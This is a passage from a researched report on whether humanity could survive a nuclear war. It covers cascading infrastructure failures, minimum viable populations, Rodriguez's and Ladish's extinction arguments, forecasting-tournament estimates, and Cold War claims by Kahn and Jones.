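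National recovery failed almost everywhere in the Americas, although tens of millions of Indigenous people live there today. The lesson for a nuclear war is that repeated blows prevent recovery, because each one strikes a society still weak from the last. The comparison is limited because conquerors did much of the harm but also kept large-scale states and trade going on the same land. These losses therefore cannot show what would happen if nobody anywhere had a working state.

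Mount Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, erupted in April 1815. The sulphur it put into the stratosphere cooled the world by roughly half a degree Celsius. Tens of thousands of people died on the surrounding islands, many of them from hunger. In 1816 frost killed crops in New England in June, July and August, harvests failed in western Europe, and grain prices soared. Typhus spread among hungry people in Ireland. Grain shipments from regions with better harvests limited the famine, and the weather returned to normal within about three years.

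The cooling after Tambora was about as large as the lasting cooling that Cheung and colleagues simulated for a war with 24 Tg of soot, but a nuclear war would cool the world for longer and damage ports and railways as well. In the 150 Tg simulation, the world cooled by 9.5 °C, nearly twenty times as much as after Tambora, so 1816 is almost useless as a guide to that case.

### How one failure causes others

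Modern countries depend on systems that need one another. Power stations need fuel, and the refineries, pumps and railways that supply it need electricity. Waterworks need power and chemicals, hospitals need water, power and medicines, and their suppliers need banks that can make payments. The National Academies warned that a breakdown in energy could disable water, food, health care and communications in unpredictable ways. Hoarding and unrest would make shortages worse, while cooperation would ease them.

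In October 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper by Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York. It brings together research on systemic risk and the collapse of civilisations. Ritchie argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could make food prices soar and water and power systems fail far from any explosion, because modern systems are built for efficiency and have little slack. He wants governments to build resilience as well as prevent nuclear use.

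Luisa Rodriguez's article *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* describes an experiment that shows how efficiency can create this danger. Participants ran an imaginary company that supplied power to ten cities, and some could send spare power from one city to another. This let them keep smaller reserves, but in computer simulations their systems were 35 times more likely to fail in all ten cities at once.

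*Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) is the best attempt to quantify linked failures. It combines plausible target lists with maps of industry and estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3 percent of the world's industrial capacity. It then uses past cases, from major hurricanes to the Second World War, to estimate how far output falls when a given share of capacity is lost. On this basis, it estimates that global industrial output would fall by about a quarter, roughly eight times the share of capacity destroyed.

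If industry had been growing by 2.5 percent a year, a fall of that size would take output back about 11 years. That would be a severe depression, but it would leave industrial civilisation in place. But the losses would be concentrated in the countries under attack, and the estimate excludes nuclear winter. Blouin and colleagues thought that electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, which can damage electrical equipment over a wide area, might make the losses much worse, but that researchers understand these effects poorly. The true losses could also be larger because, in the past cases, undamaged regions could send spare parts.

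Financial losses depend heavily on how quickly trade can be rerouted. *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (2025) simulates a war between India and Pakistan that initially costs India 2.7 percent of its economy and Pakistan 11.6 percent. The median estimate of the worldwide loss is $812 billion, less than 1 percent of the world's yearly output. If every other country could move all its trade with India and Pakistan to new partners, only those two countries would have losses. Rerouting would be much harder after a war that removed the United States, Russia and perhaps much of Europe from world trade.

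Water supply could fail from cold alone. Lamilla Cuellar, Palm and colleagues (2025), in *Frost depth increase under a nuclear winter scenario*, estimated that frost could reach up to 9 million kilometres of urban water pipes and cut off water to more than 2 billion people in 92 countries. No global map of pipes is detailed enough, so they inferred the networks from night-time lights and the extent of paved and built-up land. An earlier version, *Nuclear Winter Could Sever Urban Water Access Across the Northern Hemisphere*, gives a range of 5 to 9 million kilometres. Both versions assume a severe nuclear winter after a war between the United States and Russia, and a milder winter would freeze far fewer pipes.

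This failure also has a fairly simple remedy, which is to pile soil over the pipes. Williams, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Protection of subterranean water infrastructure in an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario*, calculated that this could cut the number of people affected by up to about 90 percent. But a city would need diggers, fuel and working crews in the months after the war, when other systems would be failing too.

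Comparisons with 1945 are difficult because the world economy has changed. NTI (2025) notes that the number of trade agreements has grown from about 50 in the 1950s to nearly 400, and that finance has become global. Trade links spread damage, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted almost a third of the world's wheat market, but they also let undamaged regions send help. The National Academies found that existing economic models could not show which effect would be larger after a nuclear war, because they assume gradual change and economies near equilibrium.

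Experts disagree about whether linked failures could end industrial society everywhere. Rodriguez reports that some of them, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, think collapse would be likely if half of humanity died, even with no physical damage. She is more optimistic, because 4 billion people would remain and some regions would suffer less. Most of the experts she spoke to thought that, in that case, power, water and food systems were very unlikely to fail everywhere at once. After a nuclear war with severe cooling, this argument would be weaker but would still apply to countries far from the fighting.

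### How small a population can last

The minimum viable population is the smallest isolated group that has a given chance, such as 95 percent, of lasting for a given time, such as 100 years. The number depends on the chance and time chosen and on the dangers the group faces. These include inbreeding, bad luck such as several years in which few girls are born, and events such as a drought or an epidemic.

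Geneticists measure the first danger with the effective population size, N, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. After t generations, the share of variety left is

(1 − 1/(2N))^t

A group with an effective population size of 10 loses 40 percent of its genetic variety in ten generations, or roughly 250 years. The loss is 10 percent at a size of 50 and 1 percent at 500. A common rule in conservation is that an effective size of 50 avoids serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 preserves the ability to adapt over the long term. Some biologists now recommend doubling both numbers.

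The effective size is usually smaller than the headcount, because not everyone has children. A group of 10 men and 90 women has an effective size of only 36 (four times the number of men times the number of women, divided by the total). Growth limits the loss of genetic variety. A group that starts with an effective size of 10 and doubles every generation loses only about 10 percent of its variety, because it loses little more once it has grown.

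Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. She notes that a smaller group would not necessarily die out, and evidence from real founder groups supports this.

| Group | Founders | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pitcairn Island, from 1790 | 9 British mutineers, 6 Polynesian men, about a dozen women | Murder and illness left one man by 1800; over 190 people by 1856 |
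| Tristan da Cunha, from 1816 | About 15 early settlers | About 260 people by 1961, with unusually high rates of asthma |
| Ashkenazi Jews | About 350 people, 600–800 years ago | About 10 million today, with higher rates of some inherited diseases |
| First Americans | Perhaps a few hundred | Probably tens of millions by 1492 |
| Norse Greenland, from about 985 | Several hundred settlers | Perhaps 2,000 people at its peak; gone by about 1500 |

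These cases show that a few dozen people can found a lasting population, but they are a biased sample because groups that died out early often left no record. The Greenland Norse were numerous enough to avoid serious inbreeding, but their settlements disappeared after about 500 years as the climate cooled and trade dwindled. Some of them may have left by sea. Pitcairn and Tristan had visiting ships, which brought goods and sometimes new settlers. For the survival of the species, the minimum number of people needed to avoid serious inbreeding is therefore less of an obstacle than food, weather and isolation.

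### Rodriguez's argument against extinction

Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and asks whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. By collapse she means that nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems stop working for more than six months.

| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
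|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same but worse, plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

In the third case, she calls extinction "fairly likely" in one sentence of her article, but this is almost certainly a slip, because her summary, calculations and conclusion all point to the opposite. She thinks the chance of extinction would pass 50 percent if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without lasting climate damage.

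Rodriguez's main reason is that survivors would be scattered, and humanity would die out only if every group did. Suppose 800,000 people live in groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all 800 die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99 percent chance for each, it is 45 percent. Rodriguez thinks 99 percent is far too high for groups that large. At 90 percent, the chance that all 80 die out is about 1 in 5,000.

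The weak point of Rodriguez's calculation is its assumption that the groups survive or fail independently. Cold would affect every group, and nobody knows how hard life would be for any of them. Suppose the chance of failure is the same for all 800 groups and is equally likely to be 90 percent or 99.9 percent. Extinction is practically impossible in the first case and has a 45 percent chance in the second, so the overall chance is about 22 percent. Using the average failure rate of about 95 percent for every group would give practically zero. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared conditions would raise her figures. A 99.9 percent chance of failure does seem extremely pessimistic for a group of 1,000 people. But her calculation makes extinction unlikely only if one is confident that no shared condition would make failure that likely.

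Scattered groups might also be too small. If 800,000 people lived in groups of 10, spread evenly over all land except Antarctica, neighbouring groups would be about 40 kilometres apart. Rodriguez expects many to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, or to signal with fires and radios. Groups might avoid one another for fear of disease or attack, but she doubts that thousands would do so for a generation. Oceans and mountains would isolate some, though survivors would tend to cluster where food was available.

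The argument depends on food stores, which would give survivors time to learn to farm and fish. Rodriguez assumes that a catastrophe that ruins infrastructure would also destroy 55 percent of these stores. The world has about nine months of food in storage, so the remainder would feed 800 million people for more than three years, or 800,000 people until it spoiled.

Survivors could live on stored food only if most of the deaths happened quickly, because in a famine people eat the stores before they die. If a war killed a few hundred million people at once and hunger killed billions later, the last survivors would find the warehouses empty. Rodriguez's third case avoids this problem by including biological weapons, which makes it a poor model of a war fought with nuclear weapons alone. But a purely nuclear war would probably leave many more than 800,000 survivors in places that could still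 grow food.

Survivors could die because they lack the skills to feed themselves. In the 1840s, more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition, a British voyage to the Arctic, died in a region where the Inuit lived by hunting. Rodriguez counters that between 1 and 2 billion people today belong to families that live by small-scale farming. In her third case, where one person in 10,000 survives, 100,000 to 200,000 of them would remain if they died at the same rate as everyone else. The number would probably be higher because many live in the tropics, far from likely targets. However, their knowledge suits their own fields and climate, and cold would make some of it useless.

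She cites research showing that people mostly cooperate after disasters, but the victims in those disasters expected help. After a nuclear war, she thinks people would fight over food until their numbers fell to what the land and stores could support. She then expects the violence to subside because people would lose more by fighting than by sharing. The war might also continue. Troops spread out in the countryside would survive better than people in cities, and a government that still had soldiers and factories could feed the army first and fight on through the famine. That could kill many millions more and delay national recovery for years, but hungry armies would struggle to reach every island and remote valley.

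Fallout is unlikely to determine whether humanity survives. Rodriguez uses an older estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout on about 30 percent of the land in the northern hemisphere. Scaling this to the present American and Russian arsenals, about 2,500 megatons, gives 7.5 percent. That area could contain billions of people, because most people live on a small share of the land, but it would exclude most of the southern hemisphere. Some of the world's roughly 440 power reactors might also melt down if their cooling failed, but Australia has only one reactor, a small one used for research.

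80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that she may have spent more time on this question than anyone else. Yet she reports spending only about an hour on whether scattered groups would find one another, one or two hours on violence, and two or three on radiation. She calls the article a first step. Her strongest points are that few people are needed to continue the species and that a nuclear war would do very uneven damage, and neither depends on her detailed estimates.

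### Whether industry could return

If industry continued in even one large region, its people could eventually help others rebuild, as the United States did after 1945. It is harder to predict what would happen if industry stopped everywhere. In a second article, Rodriguez considers a world whose survivors had gone back to hunting and gathering. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and later published it with a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong.

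Farming began independently in several regions after the climate stabilised about 11,700 years ago, so Rodriguez expects people would reinvent it. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, which makes it hard to estimate how often such a thing would happen. Rome and Song-dynasty China may have come close to it earlier, but historians disagree about whether either could have gone further. Rodriguez's rough guess is that industry would take about 10,000 years to follow farming if history started again, with a range of 500 to 30,000 years.

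She expects survivors to be much faster because they would have books, scrap metal and broken machines to copy. Her best guess for recovery is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic one is 1,000 to 33,000. Natural disasters that wipe out a species are so rare that she gives humanity a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of lasting that long. That estimate leaves out wars, new diseases and other dangers that people create.

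The usual objection is that earlier generations have used up the easily reached fuel. Britain industrialised with shallow coal, whereas much of today's oil and gas comes from deep wells that need advanced equipment. Making steel, cement and bricks takes a lot of heat. Easily reached sulphur, needed to make acid and fertiliser, is mostly gone as well.

Rodriguez answers that plenty of coal remains near the surface. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. But its coal lies under tens of metres of earth and rock, which operators remove with explosives and giant machines. People with picks and shovels could reach only the shallowest parts of such deposits, and only if they lived nearby.

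Charcoal is another possibility, and some Brazilian ironworks still use it, but the land available for growing wood limits how much can be made. Britain used about 50 million tonnes of coal in 1850. Replacing that heat with wood, at 4 tonnes of dry wood per hectare a year, would take about 19 million hectares of woodland, which is most of Great Britain. Turning the wood into charcoal first would waste at least half the energy. Charcoal could therefore support ironworking for a small population with a lot of forest, but hardly an industrial economy in a country as densely populated as Victorian Britain.

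Wind and water could provide some electricity. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill obtained more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, according to Rodriguez. An average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms, so each windmill would supply enough for little more than one person at today's standard of living. Large dams produce far more, and those in countries that escaped attack might keep running if people could maintain them.

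Losing knowledge could hinder recovery more than a lack of fuel. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 900,000 of them in countries without nuclear weapons and about 80,000 in countries with very dry regions where paper can last for centuries. But books are a poor substitute for practice, and people have lost skills even when examples of the work survived. Builders in Europe largely stopped making concrete after Rome fell, although the Pantheon was still standing. Recovery would be much easier while people who had run power stations and steelworks were still alive to teach others.

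Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is more likely than she did when she wrote the article, mainly because of global warming. If the climate stayed much hotter for thousands of years after the soot cleared, farming might be harder for survivors than it was for the first farmers. Humanity could survive in that world without ever regaining industry, which would be an existential catastrophe even though no one could say when rebuilding had failed.

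## Expert estimates of the risk of human extinction

Most people who have estimated the risk think a large nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone. Their estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to several percent. Nobody can check these figures against past cases, so the reasoning behind them matters at least as much as the figures.

### Why blast, fallout and cold would leave survivors

In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, written when the world had about 14,000 warheads, Ladish considers a war in which the major powers fire all their weapons. He puts the chance of extinction below 1 percent and argues separately that blast, fallout and cold are each unlikely to cause it.

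For blast, he assumes that each warhead yields one megaton and kills everyone within the 5 psi circle, an area of 155 square kilometres. All 14,000 warheads would then devastate 2.17 million square kilometres, about 250 times the New York metropolitan area. He puts the world's urban land at 10.2 million square kilometres, or 2 percent of a total land area of 510 million. But 510 million is the area of the whole planet, including oceans. Land covers about 149 million square kilometres, and 2 percent of that is 3 million. On his assumptions, the blasts would cover almost three-quarters of the world's urban land, not the roughly one-fifth he calculated.

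Ladish's conclusion still holds because the yield he assumed is far too high. He thinks the true average is closer to 100 kilotons. At that yield, the 5 psi circles of the world's 12,187 warheads would cover about 0.4 million square kilometres, or 0.3 percent of all land. If each weapon burned 84 square kilometres, the higher value in the earlier soot budget, the total would be about 1 million square kilometres, or 0.7 percent. Billions of people live outside cities, and most countries would not be targets.

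The same error matters more for fallout. Ladish estimates that a one-megaton explosion at ground level would contaminate about 8,000 square kilometres at more than 100 rad (1 Gy) per hour. For 14,000 such explosions this comes to 112 million square kilometres, three-quarters of the world's land. He accepts that this might in principle be enough to reach every settlement. But the American and Russian arsenals total only about 2,500 megatons. If the contaminated area grows in proportion to yield, they would contaminate only 20 million square kilometres, 13 percent of all land, even if every weapon exploded at ground level and no plumes overlapped.

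Most of that area would also be less deadly than he assumes. Fallout maps usually show the dose rate one hour after the explosion. If his does, then by the decay rule in the section on shelter, someone who spent two weeks outdoors at the edge of the area would receive 2 to 3.5 Gy, and someone who stayed in a wooden house there would receive about 1 Gy. Only about a seventh of the area would have a dose rate above 10 Gy per hour, which would kill most people in wooden houses.

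Ladish considers two ways of making fallout last longer. Attacks on nuclear power stations would spread spent fuel, but he expects it to travel no more than several hundred kilometres. Countries could also design weapons to leave long-lived fallout, but covering the Earth with it would cost about as much as the largest existing arsenals and serve no military purpose.

Ladish thinks most of the extinction risk comes from cooling. Even in the 150 Tg scenario, he notes, temperatures near the equator fall by only about 5 °C, so some farming could continue there. Groups that seized stores of food could live on them for years while they adapted. He also cites Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on the 2007 simulation of that scenario. Oman estimated the chance of such a winter causing extinction at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Ladish finds this plausible but warns that one expert's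 opinion can't replace a thorough analysis.

His other two reasons are weaker. He finds the Los Alamos case for mild cooling more convincing than the university scientists' reply, but Los Alamos had simulated only a regional war with rather sparse fuel. He also expects military planners to take nuclear winter into account when they choose targets, but war plans are secret, and as far as he knows American ones still include cities in some circumstances. A government that had already lost its own cities might see little reason to spare the enemy's.

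### Objections to this argument

Critics object that fallout would contaminate food and water long after the first weeks. Caesium-137 and strontium-90 have half-lives of about 30 years, and crops and cattle pass them on to people. Hungry people would eat food that fails today's safety limits. Radiation from the ground would also persist. Where the rate was 10 Gy per hour at first, someone who left a shelter after two weeks and then lived in the open would receive about 6 Gy more in the rest of the first six months. The radiological protection commission considers larger doses tolerable when they are spread over one to three months, so most such people would probably live. Many people would develop cancer decades later, which would shorten their lives but come too late to stop most of them from having children.

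Larger arsenals are a more serious objection, which is why Ladish limits his claim to present ones. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asks what would stop countries from building 10 or 100 times as many weapons in a future arms race. A country that expected to lose 99 percent of its weapons in a first strike might want a hundred times as many. With ten times the present yield, the fallout areas calculated above would add up to 200 million square kilometres, more than all the land on Earth. Overlapping plumes and the choice of targets would leave gaps, but the area calculation alone could no longer rule out extinction.

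A biological attack during the war would undermine the argument most. Blast, fallout and cold would be weakest in much the same places, so a country like New Zealand could escape the worst of all three, though a contagious disease could reach it by ship or aircraft. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for years after signing the treaty that banned them, and a government facing destruction might release any it had. But the war would stop most travel, and an island that closed its ports in time might keep the disease out.

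The loss of trade could harm even the safest countries. New Zealand, for example, would run short of diesel. Nobody has modelled the combined effects of cold, fallout, ultraviolet light, epidemics and lost imports. Humanity would die out only if some combination of these killed everyone in the best-placed regions, including people who already live without much industry.

### The case that survival is not assured

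Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was president of the Future of Life Institute when he wrote *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015). Since nobody knows how much smoke a war would produce or how high it would rise, he sees no basis for claiming that arsenals are small enough to guarantee the survival of most humans. The famine forecasts support this view, but it has little bearing on human extinction, because the species could survive the death of nine people in ten. The risk could also be very small even if survival is not guaranteed.

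His historical point is more relevant to extinction. Governments had nuclear weapons for almost four decades before scientists realised that burning cities might cool the world. Ord makes the same point, and he attributes most of the remaining risk to undiscovered effects and larger future arsenals.

A simple calculation shows how much such unknowns could matter. Suppose Oman's higher figure, 1 in 10,000, is right if the models include everything important, but there is a 1 percent chance that they leave out something that would make extinction 10 percent likely. The overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.11 percent, eleven times Oman's figure. Nobody knows whether 1 percent is the right figure to use. An undiscovered effect could also make the war's consequences milder, but that would lower the extinction risk only slightly, because Oman's figure is already close to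 zero.

The asteroid comparison in Toon's lecture announcement, published by CISAC, also suggests that survival is uncertain. Large land animals fared worst after that impact, which seems worrying for a species of our size, but none of them could store grain, catch fish in nets or light fires. The announcement gives no probability of extinction, and deaths "approaching the population of the planet" could still leave many millions alive. It does identify a large gap in the evidence, since nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings.

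Carl Sagan, who helped to discover nuclear winter, thought it could cause extinction. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the scientists working on it in 2020 did not suggest this, and that when asked, they said they couldn't see how it would happen. This persuaded him more than any single scientific result, because he would expect people who spend their careers on the subject to hold the most extreme views about it. The evidence is useful but limited, because climate scientists have no special knowledge of how small groups of survivors would live.

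### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people who had done extremely well in earlier contests on short-term political and economic questions, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Only 13 of the experts counted as specialists in nuclear risk.

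Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and finally showed everyone the forecasts and arguments of other groups. Participants could revise their answers after each stage, and typically spent dozens of hours taking part. They could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 and for predicting what other participants would say, which gave them a reason to take the questions about the distant future seriously.

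The table gives the median final forecasts for events caused by nuclear weapons, whether states or terrorists used them.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
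| | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was twice the superforecasters', and their estimate of the chance of extinction was more than seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a worldwide war would. Those with low forecasts argued that people on remote Pacific islands and the Arctic tundra could survive, and that it would be difficult to kill even a tenth of humanity.

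Participants also disagreed about how to turn history into a probability. Some counted no nuclear catastrophes in 77 years, and others counted one or two hostile uses of the bomb. By the rule of three, if something has not occurred in n years, one can be 95 percent confident that its yearly probability is below 3/n. For 77 years the limit is about 4 percent a year, which is too high to be of much use. Other participants counted the Cold War's near misses and guessed how likely each had been to end in war.

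Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They think participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed.

Superforecasters judged extinction 7.4 times as likely by 2100 as by 2050, but catastrophe only 2.2 times as likely. They may have expected later wars to be deadlier, though their median forecast for the world's warheads rose only from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. Or people may just find it hard to tell a risk of 0.01 percent from one of 0.07 percent.

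### Ord's estimate

Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 over the century from 2020. He splits it into a 5 percent chance of a full-scale war and a 2 percent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. He had expected a higher figure before researching his book. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview titled *The Precipice*, he guessed that humanity would survive a full-scale war but said this was not clear.

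Ord's 2 percent covers more than extinction, because it includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that opinions on the chance of recovery range from 10 to 99.9 percent. He is fairly optimistic, since civilisation arose independently more than five times. He also found it hard to see how industrial society would end in New Zealand or south-eastern Australia, although they might have to do without new microprocessors.

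Ord presents all his figures as personal judgments, accurate only to the nearest factor of ten. He also estimates that war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to existential risk this century, mainly by making other dangers worse. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war alone, so the weapons' direct effects may be the smaller part of the danger to humanity's long-term future.

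### Comparing the estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute also lists older estimates. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reported 1 percent in 2008, based on an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0.005 percent in 2015 for extinction or a collapse without recovery.

| Estimate by | Event | Period | Probability | Conditional on war? |
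|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | Extinction | After the war | 0.001–0.01% | Yes, with 150 Tg of soot |
| Ladish | Extinction | After the war | Under 1% | Yes, full-scale war |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | After the war | 2% | Yes, full-scale war |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Extinction or permanent collapse | By 2115 | 0.005% | No |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.074% | No |
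| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years from 2020 | 0.1% | No |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.55% | No |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | Before 2100 | 1% | No |

An unconditional figure includes the chance that no war happens, so comparing it directly with a conditional one is a mistake. The superforecasters' 0.074 percent looks much lower than Ladish's limit of 1 percent, but the two may be close. If extinction could happen only through war, then

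P(extinction given war) = P(extinction) / P(war)

The tournament had no question on the probability of a large nuclear war. The closest one was about a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100, to which superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance and nuclear experts 8 percent. Dividing each group's estimate for extinction, 0.074 and 0.55 percent respectively, by its estimate for catastrophe implies that such a catastrophe would have about a 1.9 percent chance of causing extinction according to superforecasters, and 6.9 percent according to nuclear experts. These figures are rough, because the ratio of two medians is not the median of each person's ratio.

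These estimates also assume a war that has already killed over 800 million people. Some large wars might kill fewer, so the chance of a large war is probably higher than 4 percent. If superforecasters had put that chance at 10 percent, the chance of extinction given such a war would be 0.74 percent, which is within Ladish's limit.

Oman's figure is the lowest of the conditional estimates, even though it assumes a nearly worst-case climate. He is the only one of these estimators who helped simulate that climate. The others may be allowing for effects outside the models, or they may be choosing numbers that just feel small.

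### What such numbers are worth

Estimates of extinction risk are clearer as numbers than as words, because someone who calls extinction "unlikely" might mean one chance in five or one in a million. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The American military chiefs put its chance of success at 30 percent but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, people understood "a real possibility" as anything from 20 to 80 percent.

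Numerical estimates can also be inconsistent with each other. In their own 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The medians were 5 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters. Two years earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had put the chance of nuclear weapons killing over 800 million people by 2050 at 1.83 percent. The smaller disaster should be at least as likely, since any event that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. The shorter period does not explain the gap, because the 2024 estimate is also lower per year. The two groups of superforecasters contained different people answering at different times, but a method that can rank these events in the wrong order will not measure the risk of extinction precisely.

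Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader pointed out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. Superforecasters and experts are probably less affected by the wording, but the tournament didn't test this on them.

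The choice of participants may also have affected the estimates. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. About 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take extreme outcomes seriously.

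Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the tournament whose answers are now known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and as individuals neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, which is a good reason to prefer medians to any one person's estimate. People who did well on the short-term questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of the long-term risks, so accuracy so far is no help in choosing between the estimates of 0.074 and 0.55 percent.

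Waiting will not settle the matter either. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method suits existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. If humanity is still alive in 2100, that will hardly favour either group, because the experts gave survival a 99.45 percent chance and the superforecasters 99.93 percent.

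Researchers can test parts of the estimates sooner. Measurements of smoke from burning buildings would narrow the disagreement about nuclear winter, which seems to account for much of the difference between the two groups. Both groups in the tournament also put the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030 at about 4 percent. Whether that happens will reveal little about the risk of extinction, which depends mostly on what would happen to the survivors.

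## What public claims about surviving nuclear war have meant

Most public claims about surviving a nuclear war have come from people arguing for a policy, such as building shelters, making threats more convincing or abolishing the weapons. Few specified who or what would survive. Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, complained that American and Soviet leaders spoke of the end of the warring nations, of civilisation and of the human species more or less interchangeably. In his farewell address, for example, President Carter imagined "the survivors, if any" living in the ruins of a civilisation. The Soviet government was a little more careful in a 1981 booklet, which described the end of civilisation as the most probable result and the destruction of all mankind as a possible one.

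### Kahn's table of post-war states

By the late 1950s many people believed that a nuclear war would wipe out mankind. Herman Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the US Air Force. In *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959), he argued instead that such a war would be a "limited catastrophe", and that the limits might depend heavily on how a country prepared. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he listed possible outcomes for the United States and called them tragic but distinguishable. The shares in the table assume a US population of 180 million.

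| Americans killed | Share of the population | Years for the economy to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | 1 |
| 5 million | 3% | 2 |
| 10 million | 6% | 5 |
| 20 million | 11% | 10 |
| 40 million | 22% | 20 |
| 80 million | 44% | 50 |
| 160 million | 89% | 100 |

Kahn was writing about national recovery. He imagined the United States as two countries, the largest cities and everywhere else. He thought the rest of the country could survive without the big cities and rebuild them in about ten years.

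History supports the upper rows of the table better than the lower ones. West Germany's recovery after the Second World War roughly fits Kahn's estimate for 20 million American deaths, but West Germany had outside help, and no industrial country has lost half its people. Kahn wrote before anyone had modelled nuclear winter. In 1959 he was confident only about the next ten or fifteen years, and only if the United States built the defences he recommended. It never built them on that scale.

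The number of years to recovery also depends on how recovery is measured. According to a 1979 study quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1985), output per head could return to its pre-war level even if only ten people survived.

Kahn also asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. None of the five meanings of "survivable" covers this question, which is about whether life after the war would be worth living. He answered that there would be much more suffering but that most survivors and their descendants could lead normal, happy lives. He argued partly that the world already contained more misfortune than people realised. He would ask people how they felt about a world in which 1 percent of babies had serious birth defects, then tell them that the existing rate was higher. This is a fair reply to exaggerated fears of radiation, but it does not show how people would feel after losing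 their families and cities.

Kahn's claim was meant partly to encourage preparation. In *In Defense of Thinking*, Kahn (1962) warned that assuming the worst makes preparing seem useless, which leads to defeatism and poor preparations. He also wanted American threats to be credible. The United States relied on nuclear threats to protect its allies as well as itself, and a government that expected to lose its whole population would have little reason to carry them out. A book quoted in Wang's *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (2014) says Kahn thought good civil defence made it useful to go to the nuclear brink on occasion. In a passage reproduced in Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), he argued that America's allies must also believe they could survive a general war, or they would find American protection too dangerous to live with.

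### Shovels and dirt

Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense and former missile planner at Boeing, made one of the most notorious claims of the Reagan years about surviving nuclear war. In 1982 he told Robert Scheer of the *Los Angeles Times* that people could shelter in a hole roofed with doors and covered with three feet of earth. "Everyone's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around," he said, according to *Time*.

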